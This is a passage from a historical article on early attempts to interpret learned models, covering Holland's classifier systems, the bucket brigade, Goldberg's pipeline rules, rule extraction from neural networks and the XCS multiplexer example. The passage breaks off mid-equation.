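# Early attempts to read learned models: classifier systems and neural-network interpretation, 1970s to early 2000s

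## What it means to read a learned model

A learned model is a computer system whose behaviour comes from parameters or rules that a training procedure sets, not from instructions that a programmer writes. Reading such a model means explaining, in terms a person understands, what it has learned and how it produces its outputs. This work is now usually called interpretability, and most people know it from large language models, but it began decades before them. Between the 1970s and the early 2000s, two research traditions took it up. One built learning classifier systems, which are programs that learn sets of if-then rules. The other trained neural networks and then tried to work out what they had learned. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published surveys of the two fields back to back, *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) on neural networks and *Classifier Systems and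 Genetic Algorithms* (Booker, Goldberg and Holland, 1989) on classifier systems.

Turing (1950) had already described the basic difficulty in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, while considering how to build a machine that could pass for a person in conversation. Turing estimated that writing the whole program by hand would take about sixty people fifty years, and suggested instead writing a much simpler "child machine" and teaching it, partly by reward and punishment. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but by methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Turing expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's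 state at every moment.

### Rules that compete and breed

The American computer scientist John Holland invented both the learning classifier system and the genetic algorithm, the search procedure inside it. In this literature a "classifier" is one if-then rule, not a program that sorts data into classes. *Genetic Algorithms*, Holland's 1992 article for *Scientific American*, explains how a string of bits can encode such a rule. Each position in the rule's condition stands for a feature of the input. A rule for recognising dogs might have a 1 at "hairy", "barks" and "chases sticks", and a 0 at "metallic" and "possesses credit cards". A wildcard, written #, matches either value, so the condition 1#0 covers both 100 and 110. The rules that match a situation compete to decide what the system does, and each rule's strength, a running score, rises or falls with the results.

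The system starts with random strings rather than rules written by a person, and the genetic algorithm improves them by a crude imitation of breeding. It picks strings that have done well, lines up two of them, cuts both at a random point and swaps the pieces to the left of the cut. For example, cutting 110110 and 001011 after the second symbol produces 000110 and 111011. Mutation then flips roughly one in 10,000 symbols. The offspring replace the weakest strings, and the cycle starts again. Holland presented it as an attraction that researchers might breed programs that solve problems "even when no person can fully understand their structure".

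Holland recounts an experiment that gives a small example of what reading a learned model involves. Robert Axelrod and Stephanie Forrest applied a genetic algorithm to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the best payoff goes to a player who defects against a cooperator. Three rounds of play can go 64 ways, so they wrote each strategy as 64 bits, one reply for each possible history. The algorithm found tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and then a better strategy, which exploited opponents who kept cooperating when it defected and returned to tit for tat against the rest. Each bit had a known meaning from the start, but most people would have learned nothing about the strategy from a printout of all 64, so someone had to work out a short description of what it did.

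### Networks of weighted units

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, its output value for a given input, and each connection has a weight, a number that training adjusts. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, then adds the products and another learned number, the bias, to get a total x. In a typical network of the 1980s, the unit then outputs 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1.

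The output of a single unit is easy to calculate by hand. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, uses a unit with five on-off inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9. When only the first two inputs are on, the total is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. Craven's unit applies a threshold, so any total above zero gives an output of 1; the logistic function would give 0.731 here. Turning on the fifth input as well lowers the total to −3 and the output to 0, or to about 0.05 with the logistic function.

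Input units carry the data and output units carry the answer. Hidden units sit between them and make networks both powerful and hard to read. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986, in *Nature*) describes backpropagation, the standard way to train networks. Suppose the unit above uses the logistic curve, and that the correct answer in the first case was 0 when the unit gave 0.731. The procedure multiplies that error by the slope of the curve at that point, 0.197, to get 0.144, which measures how fast the error would grow if the unit's total increased. Each weight then moves down in proportion to 0.144 times the activation that came through it. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight goes from 6 to about 5.986. The second weight and the bias shift by the same amount, and the last three weights don't change because their inputs were off.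 The output falls from 0.73 to 0.72. If the second input came from a hidden unit instead of the data, the procedure would also pass the error back to that unit, multiplied by the connecting weight (0.144 × 4), and use the result to correct the hidden unit's own weights in the same way. Training repeats these steps over all the examples, often for hundreds or thousands of sweeps.

The training examples specify what the output units should do, but not what the hidden units should do. The learning procedure determines when a hidden unit should be active, which Rumelhart and colleagues point out "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". No person makes that decision, so no design document records it. Hinton notes that a task typically has a very large number of qualitatively different perfect solutions, so a correct reading of one network may be false of another with the same training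 data and score.

Size makes this worse, because a typical network of the period had hundreds or thousands of weights. Craven thought that number a serious obstacle even where each weight was easy to understand. Hidden units also make inputs interact, so the effect of one input can depend on the values of several others and often can't be determined in isolation.

### Why people looked inside

Holland wanted a theory of thinking. *Adaptive Computation*, an account of Holland's work published in *Communications of the ACM* after his death in 2015, presents the classifier system as an executable theory of how a mind learns from experience. In this theory, a learner sorts the world into broad classes such as "moving object" and "stationary object", learns rules about which class follows which, and divides the classes more finely as evidence comes in. A good score on a task cannot show that a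 program learns this way, so someone has to look at its rules.

Network researchers were interested in the brain. Hinton gives two reasons for studying networks, which are that they resemble the brain much more closely than conventional computers do and that they suit parallel hardware. Rumelhart and colleagues called their training procedure, in its current form, "not a plausible model of learning in brains", so Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, puts it a little too strongly for the procedure itself when he describes the 1986 group as hunting for a plausible computational model of the human brain. The group did want to show that gradual correction of errors could build interesting internal representations, and the only way to show this was to examine a trained network and describe the representations inside it.

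A more practical motive came from expert systems, programs that answer specialist questions by applying rules that human experts supply. Such a program can justify an answer by listing the rules it used. A network trained on past cases could do a similar job without anyone having to write rules, but it then had none to list. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) warned that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Craven names medical diagnosis as a field where a system holds a position of trust and its users want to know how it reaches its decisions. In 2006, *Context-sensitive autoassociative memories as expert systems in medical diagnosis* still reported a common fear that networks were black boxes whose recommendations nobody could trust.

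Craven also argued that a readable model might help scientists find a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed, choose better input features, or see how training had corrected an incomplete theory.

The early researchers mostly wanted to learn something from their models or to persuade sceptical users to accept them. Outside medicine, they were rarely motivated by fear of what a model might do. That motive appears in later writing. For example, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argues for transparent methods on the grounds that reliability should come before capability in safety-critical systems, above all in artificial general intelligence.

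### Three questions about any reading

Whatever the researchers' motive, their result is easier to judge if we ask what they read, what vocabulary they used to describe it, and how they checked the description.

Researchers may read a single unit, a group of units, the state of the whole network at one moment, the weights, or only the inputs and outputs. Craven divides methods for extracting rules from networks into local and global methods, according to what they read. Local methods describe each unit in terms of the units that feed it, then combine these descriptions. Global methods describe the network's outputs directly in terms of its inputs. Local methods usually need less computation, but they apply to fewer kinds of network.

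A learned model can look simpler or more complicated depending on the vocabulary used to describe it. Craven describes the five-input unit with three rules: it turns on when inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on; when 1 and 2 are on and 5 is off; and when 1 and 3 are on and 5 is off. One could also say that input 1 must be on, along with at least two of "2 on", "3 on" and "5 off". Both versions are right for all 32 possible inputs, and the second is shorter only because its vocabulary includes "at least two of". Hinton makes a similar point about distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit helps code many items. Whether a representation counts as distributed depends on the language used to describe it. One can always invent a language in which the same network has one unit per concept, although the invented concepts may mean nothing to anybody.

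Even a plain vocabulary can express an enormous number of conditions. If a rule may require each of n inputs to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, there are 3^n possible conditions. This number appears in both traditions. Craven gives it as the size of the space that a rule-extraction method has to search, and Holland gives it as the number of patterns available to a genetic algorithm, which is more than three billion for strings of 20 bits.

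The most common way to check a description in the network literature is to measure its fidelity. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, define fidelity as the percentage of test cases on which the description gives the same answer as the network. Accuracy instead compares answers with the truth. If a network is right on 90 cases out of 100, a description that is right on all 100 has a fidelity of only 90%, because it disagrees with the network on the 10 cases the network gets wrong. Those mistakes may be what a user most needs to know about. Craven and Shavlik call comprehensibility problematic to measure, so they count the parts of a description instead, assuming that smaller descriptions are easier to follow.

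Researchers at the time drew up a similar list. *Understanding the data*, a web page on rule extraction that draws on the survey by Andrews and colleagues, compares methods by the expressive power of their rules, rule quality (including fidelity and comprehensibility), and "translucency", the extent to which a method analyzes the network's individual units.

### Fitting behaviour and stating mechanism

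A description can have perfect fidelity and still leave out how the model works. Raising the first weight of Craven's unit from 6 to 8 changes none of its 32 answers, so the same three rules describe both versions perfectly. But if the second weight is then halved from 4 to 2 in both versions, they give different answers when only the first two inputs are on. The original unit has a total of 6 + 2 − 9 = −1 and stays off, while the altered one has 8 + 2 − 9 = 1 and turns on. Someone could easily calculate this difference from the weights, but could not predict it from the rules alone.

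Agreement between a description and a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, however many, supports only a claim about behaviour. To support a claim about mechanism, a researcher has to examine the model's parts, or change one of them and see whether the model then behaves as the description predicts. For many purposes, a claim about behaviour is enough. A doctor who wants to know which patients a network will flag doesn't need to examine its weights, as long as the network and the patients stay much the same. Holland cared more about mechanism. *Adaptive Computation* attributes to him the view that science has to find the mechanisms that cause a system to behave as it does. On this view, a statistical model may describe the booms and busts of a stock market but leave out the buying and selling that produce them.

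Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He knew how it worked, but an outsider could learn almost nothing from even a long list of its replies, and he defied anyone to use them to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. The teacher of a learning machine, by contrast, can predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent but has little idea of the mechanism. In a classifier system, behaviour and mechanism should be easier to connect, because the rule that a person reads is the same rule that the program runs.

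## Holland's classifier systems: rules that can be read one at a time but not together

Holland proposed the classifier system in 1976. In 1978 he and the psychologist Judith Reitman described the first working one, CS-1 (Cognitive System Level 1), which learned to run a simple maze. CS-1 assigned credit only when a reward arrived, adjusting all the rules that had acted since the previous reward. Holland revised the design in 1980, and the version that became standard instead assigns credit to rules step by step as they act.

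*Computer-Aided Gas Pipeline Operation Using Genetic Algorithms and Rule Learning* (Goldberg, 1983) describes one such system in full. David Goldberg, a civil engineering student whose thesis Holland co-supervised, wanted a program that could help run a gas pipeline. Gas dispatchers, who balance supply and demand on a pipeline, explained their job to him in rules of thumb, such as taking corrective action if the line was losing 10 to 15 psi an hour. So he chose rules of the same form for his program, hoping it could advise dispatchers and store what it had learned about the pipeline for their successors.

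### One cycle of the system

The system keeps a message list, a short list of strings of 0s and 1s. At the start of each cycle, detectors encode the state of the environment as one string and add it to the messages that rules posted in the previous cycle. Goldberg compares the list to the bulletin board at a convention, where delegates pin up notes for one another.

Each rule has two conditions and a message of its own. A condition matches a message if they agree at every position that isn't a wildcard, so #1### matches all 16 five-bit messages with a 1 in the second position. A rule becomes a candidate to act when each of its conditions matches a message on the list.

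The list has limited room, so the candidates compete in an auction. Each makes a bid:

Bid = β × specificity × strength

Here β is a small constant, and specificity is the number of positions in the rule's conditions that aren't wildcards. The formula, which Goldberg took from Holland, favours rules that have been well rewarded in the past and that closely match the present situation. Goldberg adds random noise to each bid so that a new or neglected rule sometimes wins.

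The winning rules post their messages for the next cycle. Some messages also activate an effector, which triggers an action in the outside world, such as changing the flow of gas. If two winning rules would trigger incompatible actions, the system follows the one with the higher bid.

Each winner then gives its bid to the rules that posted the messages it matched. The rules whose messages matched a given condition share half the bid equally. The rules that triggered the latest action receive any reward from the environment. A small tax on strength gradually weakens rules that never contribute.

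At longer intervals, the genetic algorithm replaces a few rules. In one of Goldberg's experiments, it ran every 200 cycles and replaced two of the 30 rules. A rule's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its strength. Each offspring starts with the average strength of its parents and replaces a weak rule that resembles it, which helps preserve variety.

### How credit moves back along a chain

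Holland named the payment scheme the bucket brigade, after a line of people who pass buckets of water towards a fire. It addresses an old problem in learning, which is how to give some of the credit for a reward to rules that acted several steps earlier when the system has kept no record of them.

Suppose three rules act in turn. Rule A responds to the environment and posts a message, B matches that message and posts another, and C matches B's message and takes an action that earns a reward of 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100. With β at 0.02 and a specificity of 5, each bids a tenth of its strength. This example leaves out tax, noise and competition to keep the arithmetic short.

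In the first trial, A gives 10 for the environment's message and receives 10 from B, while B gives 10 to A and receives 10 from C, so both stay at 100. C gives 10 to B and receives the reward of 50, which takes it to 140. In the second trial, C therefore bids 14. B gives 10, receives 14 and rises to 104. In the third trial, B bids 10.4, so A gains for the first time.

| Strength after | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
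|---|---|---|---|
| 0 trials | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 trial | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 trials | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 trials | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| 10 trials | 128 | 206 | 361 |
| 50 trials | 455 | 486 | 498 |

Credit moves back one link per trial, and each rule's update depends only on its neighbours. All three strengths approach 500, where each rule gives up 50 and receives 50. Goldberg derives the general result that a rule with a constant income settles at a strength equal to that income divided by the fraction of its strength it gives up each time. If the tax is small, its bid settles at about the income.

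The scheme's weakness is that it is slow. The first rule in a chain of ten gains nothing until the tenth successful trial, and the genetic algorithm may well have replaced it by then. Smith (2008), in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems*, finds that changes in reward are extremely weakened by the time they reach the early rules in a long chain. Smith lists long chains as one of the two main places where classifier systems fell short of their theory. The other is the default hierarchy, in which a general rule relies on more specific ones to prevent its mistakes.

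### Rules for a gas pipeline

Goldberg's pipeline simulation gives the best evidence that people could read what a classifier system had learned. It ran on an Apple II and modeled a single line about 95 miles long, with daily and seasonal changes in demand. Every simulated hour, the classifier system received a 16-bit message. Fourteen bits encoded eight readings, including the pressure at both ends, the rate of pressure change, the temperature and the season, and the other two marked the message as coming from the environment. The system could choose one of four levels of inflow. It earned six points when the pressure was suitable for the season and five when the pressure was out of range but the system was correcting it at the maximum rate.

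In the first experiment, Goldberg generated 40 rules at random and let the system run for 1,000 simulated days, once with the genetic algorithm and once without it. Both versions scored better than random choices. Without the genetic algorithm, the strongest rules were what Goldberg calls a "hodgepodge", and the best of them set a particular inflow if the inlet pressure was high and the rate of pressure change was either very negative or moderately positive. With the genetic algorithm, the score was higher and the two strongest rules were much simpler:

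- If the inlet pressure is low, set the inflow to its maximum.
- If the rate of pressure change is extremely negative or moderately positive, set the inflow to its minimum.

A dispatcher would recognise the first rule at once. Half of the second also makes sense, since a line whose pressure is already rising needs less gas. But the rule also treats a collapse in pressure like a gentle rise, which is strange. The likely reason is the coding. In a simpler experiment, Goldberg encoded four levels, from lowest to highest, as 00, 10, 01 and 11. If the same code was used here, the condition 0# covers the lowest level and the third, and only #1 covers exactly the two rising levels. Goldberg points out that the pressure never fell that fast in this run, so that half of the rule had no effect. Someone who had only the rule's text couldn't know this, and would expect the system to cut the inflow whenever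 the pressure collapsed, as it does when a pipe bursts. The run never tested whether that was a good idea.

Goldberg then added leaks, as large as the flow from a four-inch hole, along with 20 rules that could report either a leak or no leak. The version without the genetic algorithm caught a high proportion of the leaks, but only because it raised the alarm so often that its rate of false alarms was worse than chance. The version with the genetic algorithm learned to avoid false alarms, and its rules show how. Two rules had come to dominate:

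- Whatever the readings, report no leak.
- If the inlet and outlet pressures are both low and the pressure is falling very fast, report a leak.

Goldberg calls the leak rule ideal for this pipeline because its conditions are exactly those that a leak of that size produces. It wasn't in the starting population, so the system discovered it. In a repeat with different starting rules, the system didn't find it. None of the rules in those runs picked out a very negative rate of pressure change. Goldberg blames the small population, which made it unlikely that any starting rule would do so. The system still did better than chance, with a different and less elegant set of rules.

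We can have some confidence in these readings because the program runs the same rules that Goldberg translated. But they cover only part of the system. For the first experiment, Goldberg lists the rules with more than three times the average strength. In the run with the genetic algorithm, that was three rules out of 40. The other 37 could still act whenever those three didn't match or lost the auction.

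He had also made the rules easier to read by restricting how they started. According to the thesis, every rule began with both conditions set to match messages from the environment, and with its own message set to one of the permitted outputs. Each rule therefore led directly from readings to an action, all of which an engineer could name. The starting rules were only partly random, although *Dynamic System Control Using Rule Learning and Genetic Algorithms*, a shorter account of the same work, describes the system as starting from a "randomly generated state of mind".

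Even in this simple form, some rules make sense only as part of a group. In Goldberg's earlier experiment, the system had to bring a sliding object to rest at the centre of a frictionless track by pushing it left or right. His handwritten solution had four rules. Two push the object back towards the centre, and without them nothing would drive it there. The other two brake it as it approaches, and without them it would swing back and forth for ever. A braking rule looks like a mistake when read alone, because it pushes the object away from the centre.

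In one test, Goldberg removed the ten best rules from a population of 40 and restarted the system with the rest. Without the genetic algorithm, the system never settled the object. Goldberg looked at its strongest rules and found that it failed because it had no effective braking rules. With the genetic algorithm, it discovered some and succeeded. Because there were only 30 rules and two possible actions, one person could still read the rules together.

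### Defaults and exceptions

The two leak rules form a default hierarchy. Read alone, the first rule means that the pipeline never leaks. It is useful only because the second overrides it in the right circumstances. Holland liked such hierarchies because a system can begin with a crude general rule and add exceptions as it finds them, which takes far fewer rules than listing every case.

In a smaller example, the correct response to a three-bit message is 0 if the message begins with 11, and 1 otherwise. The two rules "### then 1" and "11# then 0" are enough. The first rule is wrong for two of the eight messages, 110 and 111. To know what the system will do with 110, the reader has to find every rule that matches it and work out which one will win.

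The bidding formula was meant to make the more specific rule win, but it often doesn't, so a reader can't reliably tell from the text of the rules which one will win. In experiments on default hierarchies, Rick Riolo found that defaults can gain so much strength that they override the exceptions that are supposed to correct them.

Goldberg's result about steady incomes shows how this can happen. Suppose each condition includes one extra fixed position, as his did, so that the default has a specificity of 1 and the exception a specificity of 3. Without that position, the default would contain only wildcards and would always bid zero. With β at 0.1, a reward of 50 for a correct answer and starting strengths of 100, the default at first bids 10 and the exception bids 30. The exception therefore wins the cases that belong to it, so the default acts only when it is right and earns 50 every time.

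A rule's bid settles at its income, whatever its specificity. The exception's strength approaches 167 and the default's approaches 500, so both bids approach 50. If all eight messages are equally common, the gap between the bids shrinks from 20 points to less than a tenth of a point after 80 messages. With any noise in the auction, the default will then win nearly half of the exception's cases. Each time it does, it gives a wrong answer and loses a tenth of its strength, so its bid drops below the exception's until more correct answers raise it again. The text of the two rules stays the same throughout, but predictions based on it would be reliable at the start and poor by the end.

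Goldberg's leak rules may have avoided this problem because of how he set the rewards. He gave 12 points for catching a leak and at most six for a good hour without one. He did this so that the leak rule would survive even though leaks were rare, but the larger reward would also have let it keep outbidding the default rule.

Smith, an economist, traced the instability of default hierarchies to bidding that ignores risk. A traditional classifier bids according to its expected average return, regardless of how much that return varies. Writing in 2008, three decades after CS-1, Smith also said that researchers had struggled to understand these problems because nobody had defined classifier systems well in mathematical terms.

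### Messages in a private code

Goldberg could translate his rules because he had written the code for the environment's messages. Rules can also post messages for other rules, which gives a classifier system memory and lets it reason in several steps. Part of such a message may serve as a tag, a pattern that determines which other rules respond. The tag works as long as one rule posts it and another matches it, even if nobody has assigned it a meaning.

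George Robertson and Rick Riolo, in *A Tale of Two Classifier Systems* (1988), describe a chaining operator designed to create such links. It links two rules by putting a random string with no predefined meaning in the message of the first and the condition of the second.

Suppose the operator changes one rule to "if the last letter was A, post 0110100" and another to "if 0110100 is on the list, predict C". A reader who sees only the second rule can't tell when the system predicts C. To find out, the reader has to find every rule in the population that posts 0110100 and read its conditions, which may contain other tags. In another run of the same program, the link might use 1010011 instead. Wildcards complicate the search. If the second rule's condition mutates to 01101##, the rule will respond to four messages, some of which may come from rules that have nothing to do with the letter A.

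Richard Belew and Stephanie Forrest report in *Learning and Programming in Classifier Systems* (1988) that Goldberg had trouble identifying tags in his system. This problem doesn't arise in the strongest rules he translates in his thesis, because they respond to the environment and lead straight to an output.

Robertson and Riolo also tested how well a large system could learn to predict the next letter in a sequence. On the simplest task, the alphabet itself, a system with 8,000 rules and all its learning mechanisms got over 90% of the letters right. With the genetic algorithm as the only source of new rules, it got about 30%. That is much better than the roughly 4% expected from guessing, but most of the full system's success depended on mechanisms such as the chaining operator, which people had designed to fill particular gaps. The genetic algorithm very rarely produced useful chains.

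The size of the search helps explain this. There were 2 × 3^27 possible rules, or about 1.5 × 10^13, so a population of 8,000 contained roughly one in every two billion. A useful chain needs at least two sensible rules that share a tag, and neither rule benefits from the link until both exist.

The alphabet doesn't require chains, because each letter always has the same successor, but a sequence such as ABACABAC requires some memory, since A leads to B in one place and C in another. A classifier system needed internal messages for tasks of this second kind, and its rules were hardest to read on those tasks. The number of rules was another obstacle. At one minute per rule, reading 8,000 rules once would take more than three working weeks, not counting the time needed to trace the links between them.

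### What a strength figure depends on

With that many rules, one shortcut is to sort them by strength and read the strongest first, as Goldberg did. This works only if strength measures a property of the rule itself, which it often doesn't.

In the chain above, A and B end up with strengths close to 500 only because C receives the reward. If the genetic algorithm replaces C, B still passes on a tenth of its strength each trial but gets nothing back. After ten trials B has fallen from 500 to 174, and A, which still receives shrinking amounts from B, has fallen to 368. Duplicates also change the strengths. If C survives but there are two copies of B, and both regularly post their message, they share the 50 that C passes back, so each settles at a strength of 250. A reader might conclude that B had become half as useful, although the system behaves exactly as before.

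New rules cause a different distortion, because each starts with the average strength of its parents before it has been tested. In early tests, Goldberg taxed rules at 0.1% per cycle, so an unused rule took 693 cycles to lose half its strength, while the genetic algorithm ran every 200 cycles. The population filled up with overrated rules, and some inactive rules could become parents. Goldberg doubled the tax, which halved the time an unused rule took to lose half its strength and solved the problem. Someone reading a printout from one of the early tests, though, would have been unable to tell from a rule's text whether it had proven successful or was an untested descendant of a successful rule.

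A rule's strength can also depend on the timing of rewards. In the sliding-object experiment, Goldberg varied the interval between rewards, using five rules he had written himself and no noise in the auction. He expected fewer rewards to mean slower progress, and he was right for intervals of one, three and five cycles. But when he gave rewards every second cycle, the system earned almost nothing. He examined the run in detail and found that a good rule and a bad rule were alternating. Whenever one acted, its bid was deducted from its strength, leaving it slightly weaker, so the other won the next auction. The good rule always acted in the cycles without rewards, and the bad rule in the cycles when a reward was possible. Even the smallest amount of noise Goldberg tried broke this pattern and greatly improved the results.

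Goldberg had written every rule in that experiment and knew what each was for, but he didn't predict the failure. He could explain it only by using a record of the system in operation.

### The comparison with neural networks

In 1988, Belew and Forrest discussed these difficulties in systems that combine a programmer's rules with rules the system learns. They compared the two kinds on comprehensibility, explanation and predictability, among other things. A programmer's rules have an advantage on all three because the programmer chose the symbols and can say what each rule is for. Belew and Forrest asked whether anyone could understand how an evolving system reaches its conclusions. Like an expert system, a classifier system could print a list of the rules behind an answer. But some of those rules might link one random tag to another, and the rules or their strengths may have changed by the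 time the same question comes up again.

The noise in the auction makes prediction harder still. Smith points out that it can produce apparent reversals of preference, where a rule seems to rank an option higher on one occasion and lower on the next, although the rule has not changed. Smith also notes that designers of classifier systems have an advantage over economists, who must infer people's preferences from their choices. The designers have complete access to the system and can look up the exact formula behind every bid, but they lack a short account of the bids' combined effect.

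Belew and Forrest noted that designers of neural networks are in much the same position. In the debate at the time, researchers set symbolic programs, whose parts stand for things a person can name, against networks, which work at a lower level. Belew and Forrest placed classifier systems in between, because these systems learn at a low level, as networks do, but can also hold symbolic rules that a person has written.

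The physicist Doyne Farmer formalized the relationship in *A Rosetta Stone for Connectionism* (1990). He described neural networks, classifier systems and some models from biology as versions of one kind of mathematical object, a network whose nodes influence one another through connections. In a classifier system, each possible message is a node, and each rule is a connection from the messages it matches to the message it posts. The rule's strength and specificity serve as the connection's weight. The bucket brigade adjusts the weights, as backpropagation does in a neural network, and the genetic algorithm changes which connections exist.

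On this view, a reader can see from a rule's text which nodes it connects. A rule with wildcards can describe many connections at once, so 1## covers four messages with a single weight. A reader can learn less from a weight in a neural network, which is only a number. But the rule's text doesn't show what the nodes mean. The designer already knows this when the nodes are messages from the environment, as in Goldberg's pipeline. An internal message is more like a hidden unit, because its meaning depends on its causes and effects, which no person chose.

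Stewart Wilson and Goldberg's *A Critical Review of Classifier Systems* (1989) identified, among other problems, a conflict between the system's two ways of learning. Rules in a chain have to cooperate, since each depends on the next for its strength, but the genetic algorithm makes them compete for survival. In the table above, C has a strength of 361 after ten trials and A only 128. C is therefore almost three times as likely to become a parent, and A is the most likely of the three to be replaced, even though C gains no strength without it. Wilson and Goldberg discussed grouping linked rules into "corporations" that would survive or disappear together, which would also have given a reader larger units to work with.

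Researchers tried many modifications, but the full design rarely performed as Holland had hoped, and interest declined. Wilson eventually stopped selecting rules for breeding by how much reward they received, and instead selected them by how accurately they predicted it.

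## XCS and the shrinking of learned rule sets

Wilson published XCS, the eXtended Classifier System, in 1995. Its rules still have conditions made of 0s, 1s and wildcards, and a genetic algorithm still produces new ones. But a rule that always earns nothing can now be as fit as one that always earns the maximum, provided that it predicts a reward of zero. CS-1 had worked a little like this, penalising rules that overpredicted their reward, but Holland dropped the penalty when he introduced the bucket brigade. Looking back in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, Bull (2014) considers its removal perhaps the most significant change between Holland's two designs.

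### Fitness from accuracy

Each rule in XCS has a prediction p, which estimates the reward for taking the rule's action when its condition matches. It also has a running estimate of the prediction's error, ε, and a fitness, F. When an input arrives, XCS collects the rules that match it and groups them by the action they propose. For each action, it averages the predictions of the rules in the group, giving more weight to the fitter ones. It then takes the action with the highest average or, to explore, a random one. The rules that proposed the chosen action form the action set, and XCS uses the reward R to update each of them:

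1. Error: ε ← ε + β(|R − p| − ε)
2. Prediction: p ← p + β(R − p)
3. Accuracy: κ = 1 if ε is below a tolerance ε₀, and otherwise κ = α(ε₀/ε)^ν
4. Relative accuracy: κ′ = κ divided by the total κ of the action set
5. Fitness: F ← F + β(κ′ − F)

The constant β sets the speed of learning. If β is 0.2, a reward of 1,000 moves a rule's error from 100 to 180 and its prediction from 500 to 600. For a rule's first few updates, XCS sets the fitness to the plain average of the κ′ values so far.

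The constants α and ν set how harshly XCS penalizes errors. With α = 0.1, ν = 5 and ε₀ = 10, a rule with an error of 20 has an accuracy of about 0.003, compared with 1 for a rule within the tolerance ε₀. Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown trace three successive versions of the accuracy function in *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*.

This change lets a person read a rule as a general claim about the task. For example, a rule with the condition 001###, the action "answer 1", a prediction of 1,000 and an error near zero means that answering 1 earns 1,000 whenever the input starts with 001. A reader can test that claim against the task without looking at any other rule. Adding a second copy of the rule leaves the prediction at 1,000, whereas a second copy could halve a rule's strength under the bucket brigade. A rule that is right only most of the time has a large error,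 however much it earns. XCS would therefore treat Goldberg's default rule, "whatever the readings, report no leak", as inaccurate and favour narrower rules that are always right. That usually takes more rules, but the reader no longer has to work out which exceptions override which defaults.

This independence is limited, because step 4 makes a rule's fitness depend on the other rules in its action sets. When the reward comes several steps later, XCS updates a rule's prediction p partly from the highest average prediction at the next step, so p also depends on the rest of the population.

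XCS is also easier to read because Wilson had removed the message list, which leaves no internal messages with private tags to decode. But without those messages, the basic system can't remember earlier inputs, so it can't learn a sequence like ABACABAC when it sees only one letter at a time. Later researchers gave XCS a small memory register for such tasks.

### The six-bit multiplexer

The standard demonstration of XCS uses a task called the six-bit multiplexer. The first two bits of the input are an address, which selects one of the four data bits that follow, and the correct answer is the value of the selected bit. In 010100, for example, the address 01 selects the second data bit, so the answer is 1. Suppose a correct answer earns 1,000 and a wrong one earns 0. There are 64 possible inputs, and eight conditions cover them all:

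| Condition | Address and selected bit | Rule that predicts 1,000 | Rule that predicts 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000### | 00, first bit is 0 | answer 0 | answer 1 |
| 001### | 00, first bit is 1 | answer 1 | answer 0 |
| 01#0## | 01, second bit is 0 | answer 0 | answer 1 |
| 01#1## | 01, second bit is 1 | answer 1 | answer 0 |
| 10##0# | 10, third bit is 0 | answer 0 | answer 1 |
| 10##1# | 10, third bit is 1 | answer 1 | answer 0 |
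| 11###0 | 11, fourth bit is 0 | answer 0 | answer 1 |
| 11###1 | 11, fourth bit is 1 | answer 1 | answer 0 |

The eight rules in the third column solve the task. Each matches eight inputs, and no two match the same input. XCS needs all sixteen rules because it tries to learn the reward for every action in every situation, and a rule that predicts no reward for a wrong answer is perfectly accurate. A later relative called UCS, designed for tasks where a teacher supplies the right answer, keeps only rules like those in the third column. Bull reports that UCS learned faster than XCS on several benchmarks.

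A reader can see from the table that the system has learned to use the first two bits as an address, although no single rule contains that idea. Learned models are rarely easier to read than this. The clarity depends on XCS ending up with these rules rather than others among the many that would give the same answers.

### Why general rules should win

Wilson called his argument for expecting this the generalization hypothesis. The rules 001### and 0010##, both with the action "answer 1", are always right, but the first matches eight inputs and the second only four, so the first appears in twice as many action sets. XCS picks parents from within an action set, in proportion to their fitness, but picks rules for deletion from the whole population. The more general rule therefore has more chances to reproduce, and its copies should gradually displace the narrower one. If a rule becomes so general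 that it is sometimes wrong, its accuracy drops sharply and it stops reproducing.

In *XCS Classifier System Reliably Evolves Accurate, Complete, and Minimal Representations* (1998), the computer scientist Tim Kovacs proposed the optimality hypothesis, which holds that XCS can evolve a complete, accurate and maximally general description of the reward for each action in each situation.

Martin Butz and colleagues gave Wilson's argument a mathematical form in 2004. Suppose a fraction s of the positions in the population's conditions are fixed and the rest are wildcards. Given a random input, a fixed position matches half the time and a wildcard always matches. Among the rules that match, the fraction of fixed positions is therefore (s/2)/(s/2 + 1 − s), which simplifies to:

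s in the action set = s/(2 − s)

If half the positions in the population are fixed, only a third are fixed in a typical action set. On six-bit inputs, parents have two fixed positions on average, while the rules their offspring replace have three, so each round of breeding makes the population a little more general.

Mutation usually pushes the other way. It changes a symbol to one of the other two, so by itself it would lead to two-thirds of positions being fixed. Butz and colleagues combined the two pressures in one equation:

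s(next) = s + f × 2(s_A + Δ − s)/N

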